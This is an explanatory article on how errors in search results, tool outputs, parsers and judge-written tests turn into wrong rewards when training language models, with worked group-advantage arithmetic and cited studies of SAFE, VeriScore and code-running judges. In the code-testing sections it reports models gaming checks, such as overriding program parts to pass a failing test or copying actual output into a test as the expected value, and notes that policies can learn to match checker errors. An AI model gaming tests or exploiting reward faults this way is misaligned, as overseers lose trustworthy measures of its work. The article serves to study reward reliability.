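# How errors in search results and tool outputs become wrong rewards

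## What is a tool-using reward model, and where can errors enter?

A reward model is a program, now usually a language model itself, that scores the answers of another language model, called the policy, during training. The training software then adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A tool-using reward model can search the web, run code or query a service such as a calculator before it scores an answer, and the score can be wrong if the model mishandles what the tool returns.

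### Training on scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the classic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by having people mark the better of two answers, and train a reward model to predict those marks. In the third step, the language model (the policy) produces new answers, the reward model rates them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy to raise the ratings. Human judgement enters this third step only through the reward model, so Lambert calls the reward a proxy objective at best. If the policy is optimised strongly enough against a proxy, the ratings can keep rising after the answers stop improving.

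The reward model's own training fits in one line. In the notation of Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, take a question x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The reward model gives each a score r, and training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. Truth appears nowhere in the formula, so the reward model learns to reproduce the labels, right or wrong.

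Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a grade, and researchers call these models judges. A judge may score one answer alone, pick the better of two, or pick the best from a longer list. Its final score, label or preference is called the verdict.

A raw score is hard to learn from on its own, since 0.7 may be a poor result on an easy question and an excellent one on a hard question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used remedy, the group-relative advantage. The policy answers the same prompt several times (64 times in DeepSeekMath's own training), the reward model scores every answer, and the algorithm computes for each one

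advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that answer, and a negative one lowers it. Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts on a common scale, whether their scores are widely spread or close together. If all the answers score the same, the numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal. *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

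The formula also determines how strongly a wrong verdict affects training. Suppose someone asks on 25 June, "What was the weather in New York yesterday?" It was sunny on the 24th and is raining on the 25th. The policy gives eight answers, six saying "sunny" and two saying "rain". A reward model that judges correctly gives the six a reward of 1 and the two a reward of 0, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If the weather service instead returns the record for the 25th, all eight verdicts flip, and each wrong answer gets +1.73 while each right one gets −0.58. The rarer answer gets the larger advantage, positive or negative, because its reward is further from the mean.

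A single flipped verdict reaches the rest of the group too. If just one of the "rain" answers slips through with a 1, its advantage goes from −1.73 to +0.38, and the six right answers drop from +0.58 to +0.38 although the reward model scored each of them correctly. (This is arithmetic on an invented group, not an experimental result.)

The training algorithm doesn't catch these errors. *DeepSeekMath* notes that training methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and that even in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step mathematics labels by well-trained annotators, about 20% of the labels are wrong. There are also too many scores for people to check much of them by hand. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, one model judge scores 512 attempts at every training step of the search agent.

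### Why give a reward model tools?

A reward model without tools can draw only on the knowledge stored in its weights. Li and colleagues say that such a model therefore has no access to current events, makes arithmetic mistakes and tends to invent facts. Their system, Themis, was an early attempt to fix these weaknesses by giving the reward model tools.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, compared two judges on a prompt that asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. Their own judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60 Os in the two candidate letters and showed that the second letter broke the capitals rule. The other judge, which was restricted to text, counted 23 and 20, then preferred the second letter on the ground that it had more Os.

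Search can help with facts in the same way. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. A web-search tool raised agreement with the known correct choice from 63% to 81% for a judge with a bare prompt, but only from 78% to 80% for a judge with a long, careful prompt.

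Access to a tool does not always make a reward model more accurate, though. When Xu and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter model a code interpreter without further training, its average accuracy at scoring single answers on one correctness benchmark fell from 61.1% to 56.7%.

### One judgement, stage by stage

Li and colleagues divide a judgement into a thought about whether a tool would help, the tool call, the observation (the text that comes back), a written rationale and the reward. Tracing errors requires a slightly finer division, because other software often handles the tool's output before it reaches the judge. In the weather question, an error can enter at any of seven stages.

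The judge first decides which tool to use, if any. In the system of Findeis and colleagues, a language model answers a fixed set of questions about each response, such as whether running code might help, and if no tool looks useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge. The typical error at this step is failing to call a tool that is needed. If the judge treats "It was sunny in New York yesterday" as small talk, it grades the answer on style or on what it learned in training about New York in June, without checking the weather record.

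Next the judge writes the query, and it must convert "yesterday" to a date. For this reason, Li and colleagues built questions that need a call to a calendar and then one to a weather service. A judge that lacks today's date has to guess it, and if the guess is one day late, the query returns an accurate record for the wrong day.

The tool can also fail when the query is correct. Suppose the judge asks for the weather on the 24th, but the service uses another time zone and returns the weather for the 25th. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for an accurate tool output: accurate input, correct and sufficient context, and a tool that makes no mistake itself. The wrong query broke one of the first two conditions and the time-zone fault breaks the third, but the judge receives "rain" in both cases and cannot tell from that word alone where the fault lies.

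The fourth stage is parsing, in which software reduces the raw output to an observation. Xu and colleagues keep only the final line of an error message, to save space, and Findeis and colleagues pass on only the last conclusion of their code tool. But parsing can remove a detail needed to catch an error. For example, if the weather service returns "2023-06-25, New York, rain", a parser that keeps the conditions and drops the date removes the only sign that something is wrong.

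Even when the judge receives the full record, it still has to interpret it. It may read the wrong row in a table that covers several days, or mistake a forecast for a measurement. Often nothing else checks its interpretation. Findeis and colleagues, for example, note that their fact-checking tool relies on the language model's own judgement of the web results.

The judge then combines the observation with other evidence, such as its own knowledge, a second search or details in the answer. It can give a piece of evidence too much or too little weight. For example, it might accept the service's "rain" over a newspaper report of a dry Saturday, or dismiss a correct record because it conflicts with a confidently worded answer.

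The reward model produces the score last, and the score can contradict everything before it. In Li and colleagues' design, the language model writes the rationale and a separate output layer then computes the score, so the two need not agree. The text-only judge similarly contradicted its own reasoning when it preferred 20 Os to 23 for having "more".

### Visible and silent, accept and reject, random and systematic

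Some tool errors are visible, such as when the service times out, the code crashes, or the search comes back empty. But when the service returns "rain" for the wrong day, the observation looks exactly like a correct one. Sun and colleagues call such errors silent, and note that a mistake inside the tool itself usually comes with no error message.

Language models catch far fewer silent errors than explicit ones, at least when they act as agents. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and trading, and put faults into the tools they called. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so in only 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

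Even that second figure overstates how well the agents detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault. Compared with that baseline, a plausible wrong value raised the reporting rate by 32 percentage points and an explicit error raised it by nearly 65. None of these models was working as a reward model. A judge whose whole task is checking might do better, but it might also do worse, because Kraishan's agents had a job to finish and could run into the consequences of a bad value later.

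The policy receives the verdict, which can be wrong in two ways. A false accept treats a wrong answer as right, and a false reject treats a right answer as wrong. The wrong-day record causes both, since it leads the reward model to pass "rain" and fail "sunny", but many faults cause mostly one kind of error. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a simple rule, with no judge, that requires an exact match with the reference answer. This rule would fail "Wilhelm Röntgen" where the reference has "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Such a rule produces many false rejects and hardly any false accepts.

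The Röntgen error also recurs whenever the policy gives a shorter form of a name, so over many prompts the policy learns to write names out in full. An error like this, tied to a recognisable kind of answer, is systematic. A time-out that affects one call in fifty, whatever the answer, is a random error. It weakens the training signal but doesn't push the policy towards any particular mistake, and its effects mostly average out with enough prompts.

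The same kind of fault can cause random or systematic errors in the reward. If a weather service occasionally mixes up its days, the errors are close to random. If it always runs a day ahead, every answer that gives today's weather as yesterday's earns a reward it shouldn't. The policy usually receives the score without the tool output behind it, so nothing in its training distinguishes a reward for a correct answer from a reward for matching the tool's error.

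Some tool errors don't change the verdict. If a weather tool returns the record for the wrong day but both days were sunny, the grade is still right. Sun and colleagues therefore count a deviation in a tool's output as critical only when it makes the final result worse. This is reasonable for a single task, but it means that testing a reward model only on its verdicts can miss a faulty tool. A weather service that returns the wrong day's record would pass every check during a dry spell, and the fault would go unnoticed until the weather changed.

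### Why a cited tool looks like proof

A verdict that quotes a search result reads as if someone had checked the matter. Li and colleagues consider the reward model's written steps a strength because they let people see how it arrived at a score, but one of their own examples shows how these steps can mislead. The question was why people still vouch for supply-side economics, and the answer gave a textbook definition of it. The reward model searched for "What is Supply-Side economics?" and found a definition in nearly the same words. It called the answer's accuracy "unquestionable" because it matched the tool's output, then gave it a high score.

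The match shows that two texts agree, but they might agree because both come from the same source. The search also checked only the definition, while the question was why people believe in the theory, which the answer barely addresses. Neither point appears in the rationale.

A model can also write a fluent rationale for a tool output that is false. Sun and colleagues gave language models a broken calculator and found that they tended to copy its wrong result and make up a justification for it, even on sums where the models did much better without a calculator. Although those models were solving problems rather than grading answers, a judge writes its rationale by the same process, after it sees the tool output, so a rationale is weak evidence that the judge checked anything.

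An auditor can find some errors by reading the log. If "2023-06-25" appears beside a question about the 24th, the auditor will spot the mistake in seconds. But at 512 verdicts a step, hardly anyone will read the log. And if the parser has already dropped the date, the log contains only a weather service, a clear observation and a verdict that follows from it, so the error isn't visible.

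## How do bad search results distort a factuality reward?

The answer to the weather question depended on a single fact, but a biography may contain thirty. A factuality reward has to check each one and combine the labels into one number. SAFE and VeriScore, two search-based checkers from 2024, work this way. Both are old for the field, but researchers still use them to score models, and some training methods use the same counts as a reward.

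### From an answer to a score

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its steps in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. A language model first splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title, and discards facts that look irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query and collects the results, five times by default, then decides whether they support the fact. SAFE uses only the top three snippets (short extracts on the results page) from each search and doesn't open the pages themselves. Even so, checking one answer takes about 28 minutes if the steps run one after another, and costs about 50 cents.

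*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that someone could check, skipping advice, opinion and fiction. It uses each claim as a search query and gives a language model up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link. The model then decides whether the results support the claim.

The score combines accuracy with length. Let T be the number of claims in the answer, S the number that the checker labels as supported, and K the median number of claims in answers to that kind of prompt. Then

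precision = S ÷ T

recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When S is below K, the last line reduces to 2S ÷ (T + K). With K at 20, an answer with 24 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 0.82. Each true claim that the checker wrongly rejects lowers the score by 0.045.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric. The best source on the use of such counts in training is *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which reports attempts to reproduce five factuality methods. Three of them score the claims in long answers. FLAME ranks a model's answers by S ÷ T and trains on the ranking. FactGRPO gives a reward of S ÷ (1 + T), to which smaller terms for detail and relevance can be added. FactAlign marks a whole answer as desirable if its SAFE score is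 above the model's own average and as undesirable otherwise, so one mislabeled claim can reverse the training signal for an answer near that threshold.

### Mistakes before the first search

A checker can go wrong before it searches. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators reviewed 451 facts that SAFE had extracted and found 12.68% of them incomplete, usually because the rewriting step had lost necessary context. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", an example from Zhao and colleagues, is impossible to look up without knowing which film it refers to. The annotators also found that SAFE extracted an average of 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24. A missed fact never gets a label, so if it is false, it doesn't lower the answer's reward.

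Splitting a response too finely can also make a single good or bad search result count several times, because the resulting claims overlap. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE produces four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

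But when Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to score the same answers twice, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them. An answer's reward can therefore change between runs even if the search engine returns the same pages.

### How a search result becomes a wrong label

The simplest search fault is a result that doesn't contain the evidence. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim that Antonio Gasalla, an Argentine actor, has appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim, but SAFE received only snippets with his birth date and a few film titles, and labelled it unsupported. Some snippets also ended with "Missing: career plays", Google's note that a page lacks some of the search words. A language model can mistake this for evidence that the plays don't exist.

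More searching doesn't necessarily help, because repeated searches can return the same misleading text. SAFE also rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its five searches kept returning the same snippet, which gave "75 wins & 50 nominations" and then mentioned the Academy Awards. The 50 nominations were the film's total across all awards, but SAFE counted them as Oscar nominations.

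A stale page can make a checker accept a wrong answer and reject a correct one. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who has the most Album of the Year wins. Pages from before February 2024 show Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea tied with four wins each. If the record has changed since, a checker that relies on such a page will accept an answer that repeats the tie and reject one that gives the current record. The page was correct when it was written, so nothing in the text looks wrong.

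Trusting the newest page may not fix this, because a newer page may answer a slightly different question. In the same example, a 2026 page names Taylor Swift as the person with the most wins among artists. That is correct for a narrower group, but a checker can mistake it for an update. Shared names cause similar errors. *City of Men* is both a television series and a film, and Zhao and colleagues found that even human annotators disagreed over the claim that it is a TV series. A checker that retrieves the film's page has apparent grounds to reject a true claim about the series.

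Copied pages can make a rule that favors the newest page fail. An unreliable site can republish the old tie in 2026, which gives an outdated claim a new date, or it can invent a record holder. Hu and colleagues list both as distractions. If several sites copy the same text, the checker may count them as separate confirmations even though they share one origin.

Search results can also disagree with each other. Under VeriScore's original definitions, a claim counts as supported only if no result contradicts any part of it. One bad page among ten can therefore keep a true claim from counting as supported, even if the other nine confirm it. Such conflicts were rare in Song and colleagues' data, where only 7 of 320 claims had evidence on both sides. The claims mostly concerned settled matters such as history and science, so conflicts may be more common for facts that change.

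The search query can also favour the claim it is supposed to test. VeriScore uses the claim, word for word, as its query. Suppose an answer says an actor was born in 1943, but the correct year is 1942. A query containing "born in 1943" favours pages with that date, including any that repeat the mistake, while a neutral query for the actor's date of birth does not. The supply-side economics example had a related weakness, because the reward model searched for a definition and took the match as proof. The risk from leading queries is inferred from VeriScore's design, and it is uncertain how often they cause a false claim to be accepted.

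### When "not found" counts as "false"

Most of these faults leave the checker without clear evidence, so a lot depends on how it handles unclear cases. VeriScore began with three labels, which were supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Song and colleagues asked people to apply these labels to 320 claims, using the search results that the checker would see. The annotators marked 176 claims (55%) as supported, 9 (2.8%) as contradicted and 135 (about 42%) as inconclusive.

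Song and colleagues merged contradicted claims with inconclusive ones under a single label, "unsupported", because contradicted claims were so rare. Language models had also done worse when prompted to use all three labels. Of the 144 claims with the merged label in this sample, only 16 had any evidence against them (9 contradicted claims and 7 with evidence on both sides). A reward built on this label therefore mostly penalises claims that the search results didn't settle.

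SAFE's labels have the same problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which used SAFE to help a language model reach overall verdicts on answers, describes SAFE's three labels as supported, irrelevant and unsupported. These labels don't distinguish a claim that the evidence refutes from a claim on which the search found nothing.

Some of the unsettled claims may well be false. For example, Song and colleagues searched at length for evidence that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. They found nothing for or against the claim. If a model invented that detail, it deserves a low score, but a true detail from a specialist book would get the same score. Song and colleagues also examined 40 rejected claims closely and found no direct contradictions. Each claim lacked a snippet that mentioned it or one that connected its parts.

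This penalty is uneven. A search snippet often repeats a short encyclopaedic statement almost word for word, but a reader may need to combine several documents to check a claim about why something happened or about a person's influence. In Song and colleagues' sample, claims from model-written biographies averaged 7 words, while claims from answers to everyday "explain it to me" questions averaged 12. Long claims are more likely to end up inconclusive, so a policy that explains things could score lower than one that lists dates, even if both are equally accurate.

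Restoring the third label, "not enough information", would help only if the checker used it. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to search for evidence and label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Larger models tended to avoid the third label and to choose definite verdicts with more confidence. Among the definite verdicts, those with lower confidence were also less accurate. Larger models may therefore guess when a search is inconclusive, and the guess then counts toward the reward as if it were a finding.

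### Failing with the right page in hand

If missing pages were the whole problem, a better search engine would solve it. The work by Hu and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least for facts that change quickly. They tested 13 language models on questions from three existing datasets, with and without web search. Search raised the best model, GPT-5.4, from 48.6% to 70.1%. It helped some small models much less: Qwen3-8B went from 11.8% to 16.0%. This matters for rewards because a checker has to label thousands of claims, and cost pushes developers towards small models. (Song and colleagues, for example, trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as a cheap verifier.)

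To find the cause of each failure, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then ran the model again with only the correct documents. If it still failed, they attributed the failure to its interpretation of the evidence. If it succeeded, they put back the rest of the search results, along with any correct documents the original search had missed. A model that then failed could interpret the evidence correctly by itself but not alongside the other pages.

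For the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this kind of distraction was the main cause of failure. The automatic diagnosis agreed closely with human checks (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and its few mistakes overstated retrieval failures. Models had looked more robust in earlier tests, but Hu and colleagues point out that in two of the most similar earlier benchmarks, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a model could do well by always choosing the latest document.

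These models were answering questions, not scoring other models. A judge's task is somewhat different, since it starts from a proposed answer and only needs to decide whether the evidence supports it. That could make the task easier, but it could also make distraction worse, because the judge may stop searching once it finds a stale page that agrees with the proposed answer.

Reference answers also go stale. Hu and colleagues examined errors in the datasets themselves and found that 86% came from changes in the world. The correct answer had changed in 76% of the errors, and the original source page no longer supported it in another 10%. A reward that compares answers with a stored reference can therefore mark an up-to-date answer wrong, even without running a search.

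There is also evidence of the opposite weakness, where the model relies too little on the search results. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then removed those sentences and asked again, repeating this for several rounds. Once the evidence is gone, a fact-checker that depends on it should answer "not enough information".

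Off-the-shelf models often kept their verdict instead. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a model could lose the one sentence that proved it and then cite an unrelated sentence for the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues measure this as

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal ÷ accuracy before it)

which is 1 if every correct verdict disappears with its evidence and 0 if none does. The verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, never fell to the level they should have reached, even after repeated removals. Some persistence is legitimate, because a document can contain a second good sentence that nobody marked as evidence. But each round also removes whatever the model cited last, so that explanation gets weaker as the rounds go on.

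The two results are consistent if the model relies on memory when evidence is missing. Facts about Queen appear often in a model's training data, so it can answer without the sentence. Hu and colleagues often ask about events after training, about which the model knows little that could contradict a misleading page. A search-based reward may then depend partly on memory for familiar facts and heavily on search results for new ones, where those results are most likely to conflict.

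### Comparing checkers with people

Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert human raters, according to Findeis and colleagues, but those raters are a weak standard for judging how often these faults produce a wrong label. In Findeis and colleagues' own test with planted errors, three human annotators agreed with the known correct choice only about 77% of the time, even after excluding ties.

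Zhao and colleagues independently tested SAFE on 786 facts from 18 biographies. Three students with full internet access labelled the facts, and their majority vote served as the truth. SAFE agreed with it on 84.48% of the facts, leaving about 122 disagreements, or nearly seven per biography. FActScore, an earlier checker that compares every fact with one Wikipedia page, agreed on 69.97%. Zhao and colleagues' own system, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single web search only if that fails, agreed on 89.31%. They attribute its higher agreement to the fuller context of a Wikipedia page and the smaller number of noisy snippets.

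An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a checker's errors come from wrongly accepting claims or wrongly rejecting them, and this matters a great deal for a reward. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, with two of them labelling 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They used the same kind of web results as VeriScore. On claims where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

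About a third of the rejected claims had support in the search results that the checker missed. These reading errors are in addition to the true claims for which the search found nothing. The 97% figure shows that the results supported the accepted claims, but those claims could still be false. The rules told annotators to ignore their own knowledge, so a stale or copied page would have persuaded them as well as the checker. The audit was also small, and the annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the web labels.

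Human labels can also be wrong, so a disagreement with an old human label is weak evidence that a checker is wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) compared a checking agent's verdicts with the expert labels in the ExpertQA dataset, and the two disagreed on 90 of 200 claims. Fourteen of those claims could not be checked. Experts then relabelled 30 of the rest without knowing the source of each label, and they agreed with the agent on 28. The experts were free to use search engines and language models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the agent.

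### Changing the evidence source

If search results determine the labels, changing the source should change the scores. Amatya and colleagues tested this on about 490 biographies per model. After checking the claims against web results, they used the same language model to check them again against each person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

Precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote long answers. For the untrained base model, it dropped from 35% to 14%, although the answers were identical. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Individual articles leave out a lot, as FActScore's low score already suggested. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does.

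The ranking of the methods also changed with the evidence source. This matters more for a reward than a uniform drop, which would do little harm because training depends on how answers compare with one another. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the base model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's advantage with Wikipedia was statistically significant. Training itself changed precision very little by comparison. With web evidence, the four methods that wrote full biographies scored between 28% and 34%, against 35% for the base model.

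A more reassuring result comes from Amatya and colleagues, who found that the choice of source made little difference when they compared FactAlign's published model with its base model on a different set of prompts. The published model scored 2.68 points higher with web search and 3.13 points higher with an index of 33 million Wikipedia passages. The source may have mattered less here because searching all of Wikipedia is a much broader check than consulting a single article, but this was only one pair of models. All these swaps concern the scoring of finished models, so they don't show what a policy would have learned if its reward had used the other source from the start.

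The choice of judge also affects factuality scores. Amatya and colleagues regraded short answers with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of GPT-4o. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, up to a third of the labels changed, and the base model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. The same two methods ranked lowest under both judges, but FLAME replaced FactAlign at the top. The judges graded these answers without a search, so the changes came entirely from switching the judge model.

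### A lookup that free-form questions can't use

In KnowRL, another of the five methods, a bad lookup can silently disable part of the reward. The reward adds together a term for format, a term for a correct final answer, and a factuality term that compares facts in the model's reasoning with Wikipedia. KnowRL is designed for short questions with a known answer.

The factuality term finds Wikipedia pages by title, which works if the training data supplies a title such as "Lanny Flaherty". A question such as "Why do people still vouch for supply-side economics?" has no page title, so there is nothing to look up. Amatya and colleagues found that on free-form prompts only the correct-answer term still carried a signal. The format term had also failed, because the model never produced the tags that the term requires.

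In group-relative training, if the lookup fails in the same way for every answer to a prompt, the factuality term adds the same amount to each score and leaves the advantages unchanged. Factuality then has no effect on training for that prompt. This failure is easy to overlook because training continues and the total reward still goes up and down.

The released code also dropped an opening tag from the text before it reached the factuality check. This cut the number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per response and left two fifths of responses with none. Amatya and colleagues repaired the tag, which restored the factuality signal. The problem would have been hard to locate from the average reward alone.

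### How the less accurate answer can win

The errors so far would matter less if they hit all answers equally. A short calculation shows what happens when they don't. For a large number of claims, the expected share that the checker labels as supported is

true share × (1 − false-reject rate) + false share × false-accept rate

Suppose two answers make 20 claims each. Answer A covers obscure details, and 18 of its claims are true. Answer B covers only well-documented details, and 15 of its claims are true. The checker wrongly rejects 15% of true claims about obscure details, because pages about them are hard to find, but only 2% of true claims about well-documented ones. It wrongly accepts 30% of false claims in both answers.

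| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| True claims accepted, on average | 18 × 0.85 = 15.3 | 15 × 0.98 = 14.7 |
| False claims accepted, on average | 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 | 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 |
| Measured share supported | 15.9 ÷ 20 = 0.795 | 16.2 ÷ 20 = 0.81 |

B gets the higher reward even though it makes five false claims and A makes only two. B loses less reward from the checker wrongly rejecting true claims, and its extra false claims give the checker more chances to accept one by mistake.

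The gap is only 0.015, but the group-relative advantage rescales it. If A and B are the only two answers in the group and get these average scores, B receives an advantage of +1 and A receives −1, as they would with a much larger gap. With correct labels, A would have received +1 and B −1.

These error rates are invented, and the result depends on them. With the same false-reject rates, the order reverses only if the checker accepts more than 20% of false claims. Amatya and colleagues' audit points to far fewer false accepts than that, at least where the search results are sound. It also points to many more false rejects than assumed here, and those can reverse the order almost on their own. With false accepts at 3%, A still loses once the checker rejects more than about 18% of its true claims. The reversal depends on how much the checker's error rates differ between obscure and well-documented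 claims, which the audit doesn't separate.

This difference may already affect some published findings. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of various lengths and found that the share of supported facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They attribute this to the model running out of facts it knows well and turning to less certain ones, which is plausible and supported by their experiments. But the later facts are probably also mentioned on fewer pages, so a checker that rejects whatever it can't find would show some decline even if every sentence were true.

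## How do crashed code and misread outputs become wrong verdicts?

Running a program can lead to a wrong verdict, even though it looks like a firmer check than searching the web because the output is either right or wrong. The judge still needs a test with the correct expected output, a working machine to run it on, and software that reads the result properly. Suppose the policy writes a correct function that returns the median of a list. The judge might write a test that expects 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, when the median is 2.5. The sandbox (the isolated environment that runs the code) might time out or lack a library. A test suite that came with the task might call the function by a name the task never mentioned. Or the code might run properly, but a parser set to match "2.5" might reject "5/2".

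In all four cases a correct function fails, and the policy receives the same low score. Some of these faults can also let a wrong answer pass.

### A gain on hard problems, a loss on easy ones

Findeis and colleagues measured how running code changes a judge's accuracy. Their code tool could write unit tests (short programs that run a function and compare its output with an expected value), run them and draw a conclusion. They tested it on 310 competition problems from the APPS dataset, each paired with a correct solution and a failing one by GPT-4. The tool raised agreement with the known correct choice from 38% to 72% for the judge with the long, careful prompt, and from 31% to 71% for a judge built on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

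The gains look so large partly because the judges without tools did worse than guessing, choosing the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. This may be because language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. Running the code largely overcame that preference, but the better of the two judges that ran code still picked the failing program in more than a quarter of pairs.

On HumanEval, a set of easy programming tasks, adding the tool made the judges worse, cutting agreement by up to 9 points. Judges built on GPT-4-class models already chose correctly more than 97% of the time without it. Findeis and colleagues say noise from the code-execution pipeline may be the cause, but they don't establish this.

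A noisy tool could produce both results. Let a be the judge's accuracy without the tool, f the share of its wrong verdicts that the tool fixes, and s the share of its right verdicts that the tool spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

Suppose a tool corrects half of a judge's wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of its right ones (both rates are invented). A judge that starts at 38% accuracy would gain 29 points, while one that starts at 97% would lose more than 3, because it has few wrong verdicts to correct and many right ones to spoil.

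Code execution had mixed effects on maths too. On 483 problems from RewardMATH, it raised the long-prompt judge's score from 87.9% to 92.6%. But on 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, that judge did better without tools than any of the tool-using versions, which stayed around 56%. Two of the 116 reference answers were wrong. On those two problems, the tool-using judges consistently picked the correct answer, and the benchmark counted their choices as errors.

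All these tests used older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, so newer judges may gain more from running code or lose less.

### Tests that the judge writes itself

If a task comes without tests, the judge has to write them. Most of the evidence on how well language models do this comes from software engineering, not from reward models. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined thousands of model-written tests and reports that 10.0% of them didn't compile and 9.7% failed when they ran. In 623 tests, roughly 4% of the total, the expected result was wrong.

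If a test doesn't compile, the judge can see the error and rewrite the test. But a test with a wrong expected result runs normally and reports a failure, just as it would if the policy's code were wrong, so nothing in the output shows that the test is at fault.

The share of bad tests varies a lot with the model and the method. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only about 40–50% of tests were usable. It also describes models that responded to a failing test by writing extra classes to override existing parts of the program, instead of changing the test. A judge that did the same could test its own code instead of the policy's.

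Judges also usually read the answer before they write the test, so the test can repeat the answer's mistakes. An independent tester can avoid this problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes "misguided" tests, which a model writes after seeing faulty code and which treat the fault as the intended behaviour. Such a test passes the faulty code and fails the repaired version. If the policy's median function wrongly returns 2 for the list above, a judge that takes its expected value from the function will accept the mistake, and will reject a correct rival answer if it applies the same test there.

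Repairing a failed test can have the same effect. In an example from *CITYWALK* (2025), GPT-4o copied the program's actual output from an error message into the test as the expected value. The test then passed, but it checked only that the program still produced that output.

Harder tests don't reliably solve this problem. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, found a trade-off between choosing inputs that expose errors and predicting the correct output for them. For example, the median of a one-number list is obvious, but almost any faulty median function will get it right too. A long, unsorted list with an even number of entries is more likely to expose a fault, but the judge is also more likely to get the expected value wrong.

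A common reward is the number of tests that a program passes, and using many tests can make up for some wrong ones. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this usually works because wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs. To pass a wrong test, a program has to make the same mistake as the test, and most questions have many possible wrong outputs. The argument fails when the output can only be yes or no. There is then only one wrong output, so any program that gets the test's input wrong will pass a wrong test.

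*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it uses model-written tests as the reward. Individual tests from its 8-billion-parameter model were worse than those from Llama 3.1 70B, but the smaller model's tests gave more accurate verdicts when many were combined by vote. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the smaller model's tests. If that is right, voting should help much less when every test repeats the same misreading of the task.

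### When the sandbox fails

Most sandbox failures are visible when they happen, but a scoring script that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for everything else discards that information, because a crash gets the same score as a wrong answer. A judge that receives the error message can at least detect that something broke. Xu, Chen and colleagues' code-running judge receives a shortened version of the message.

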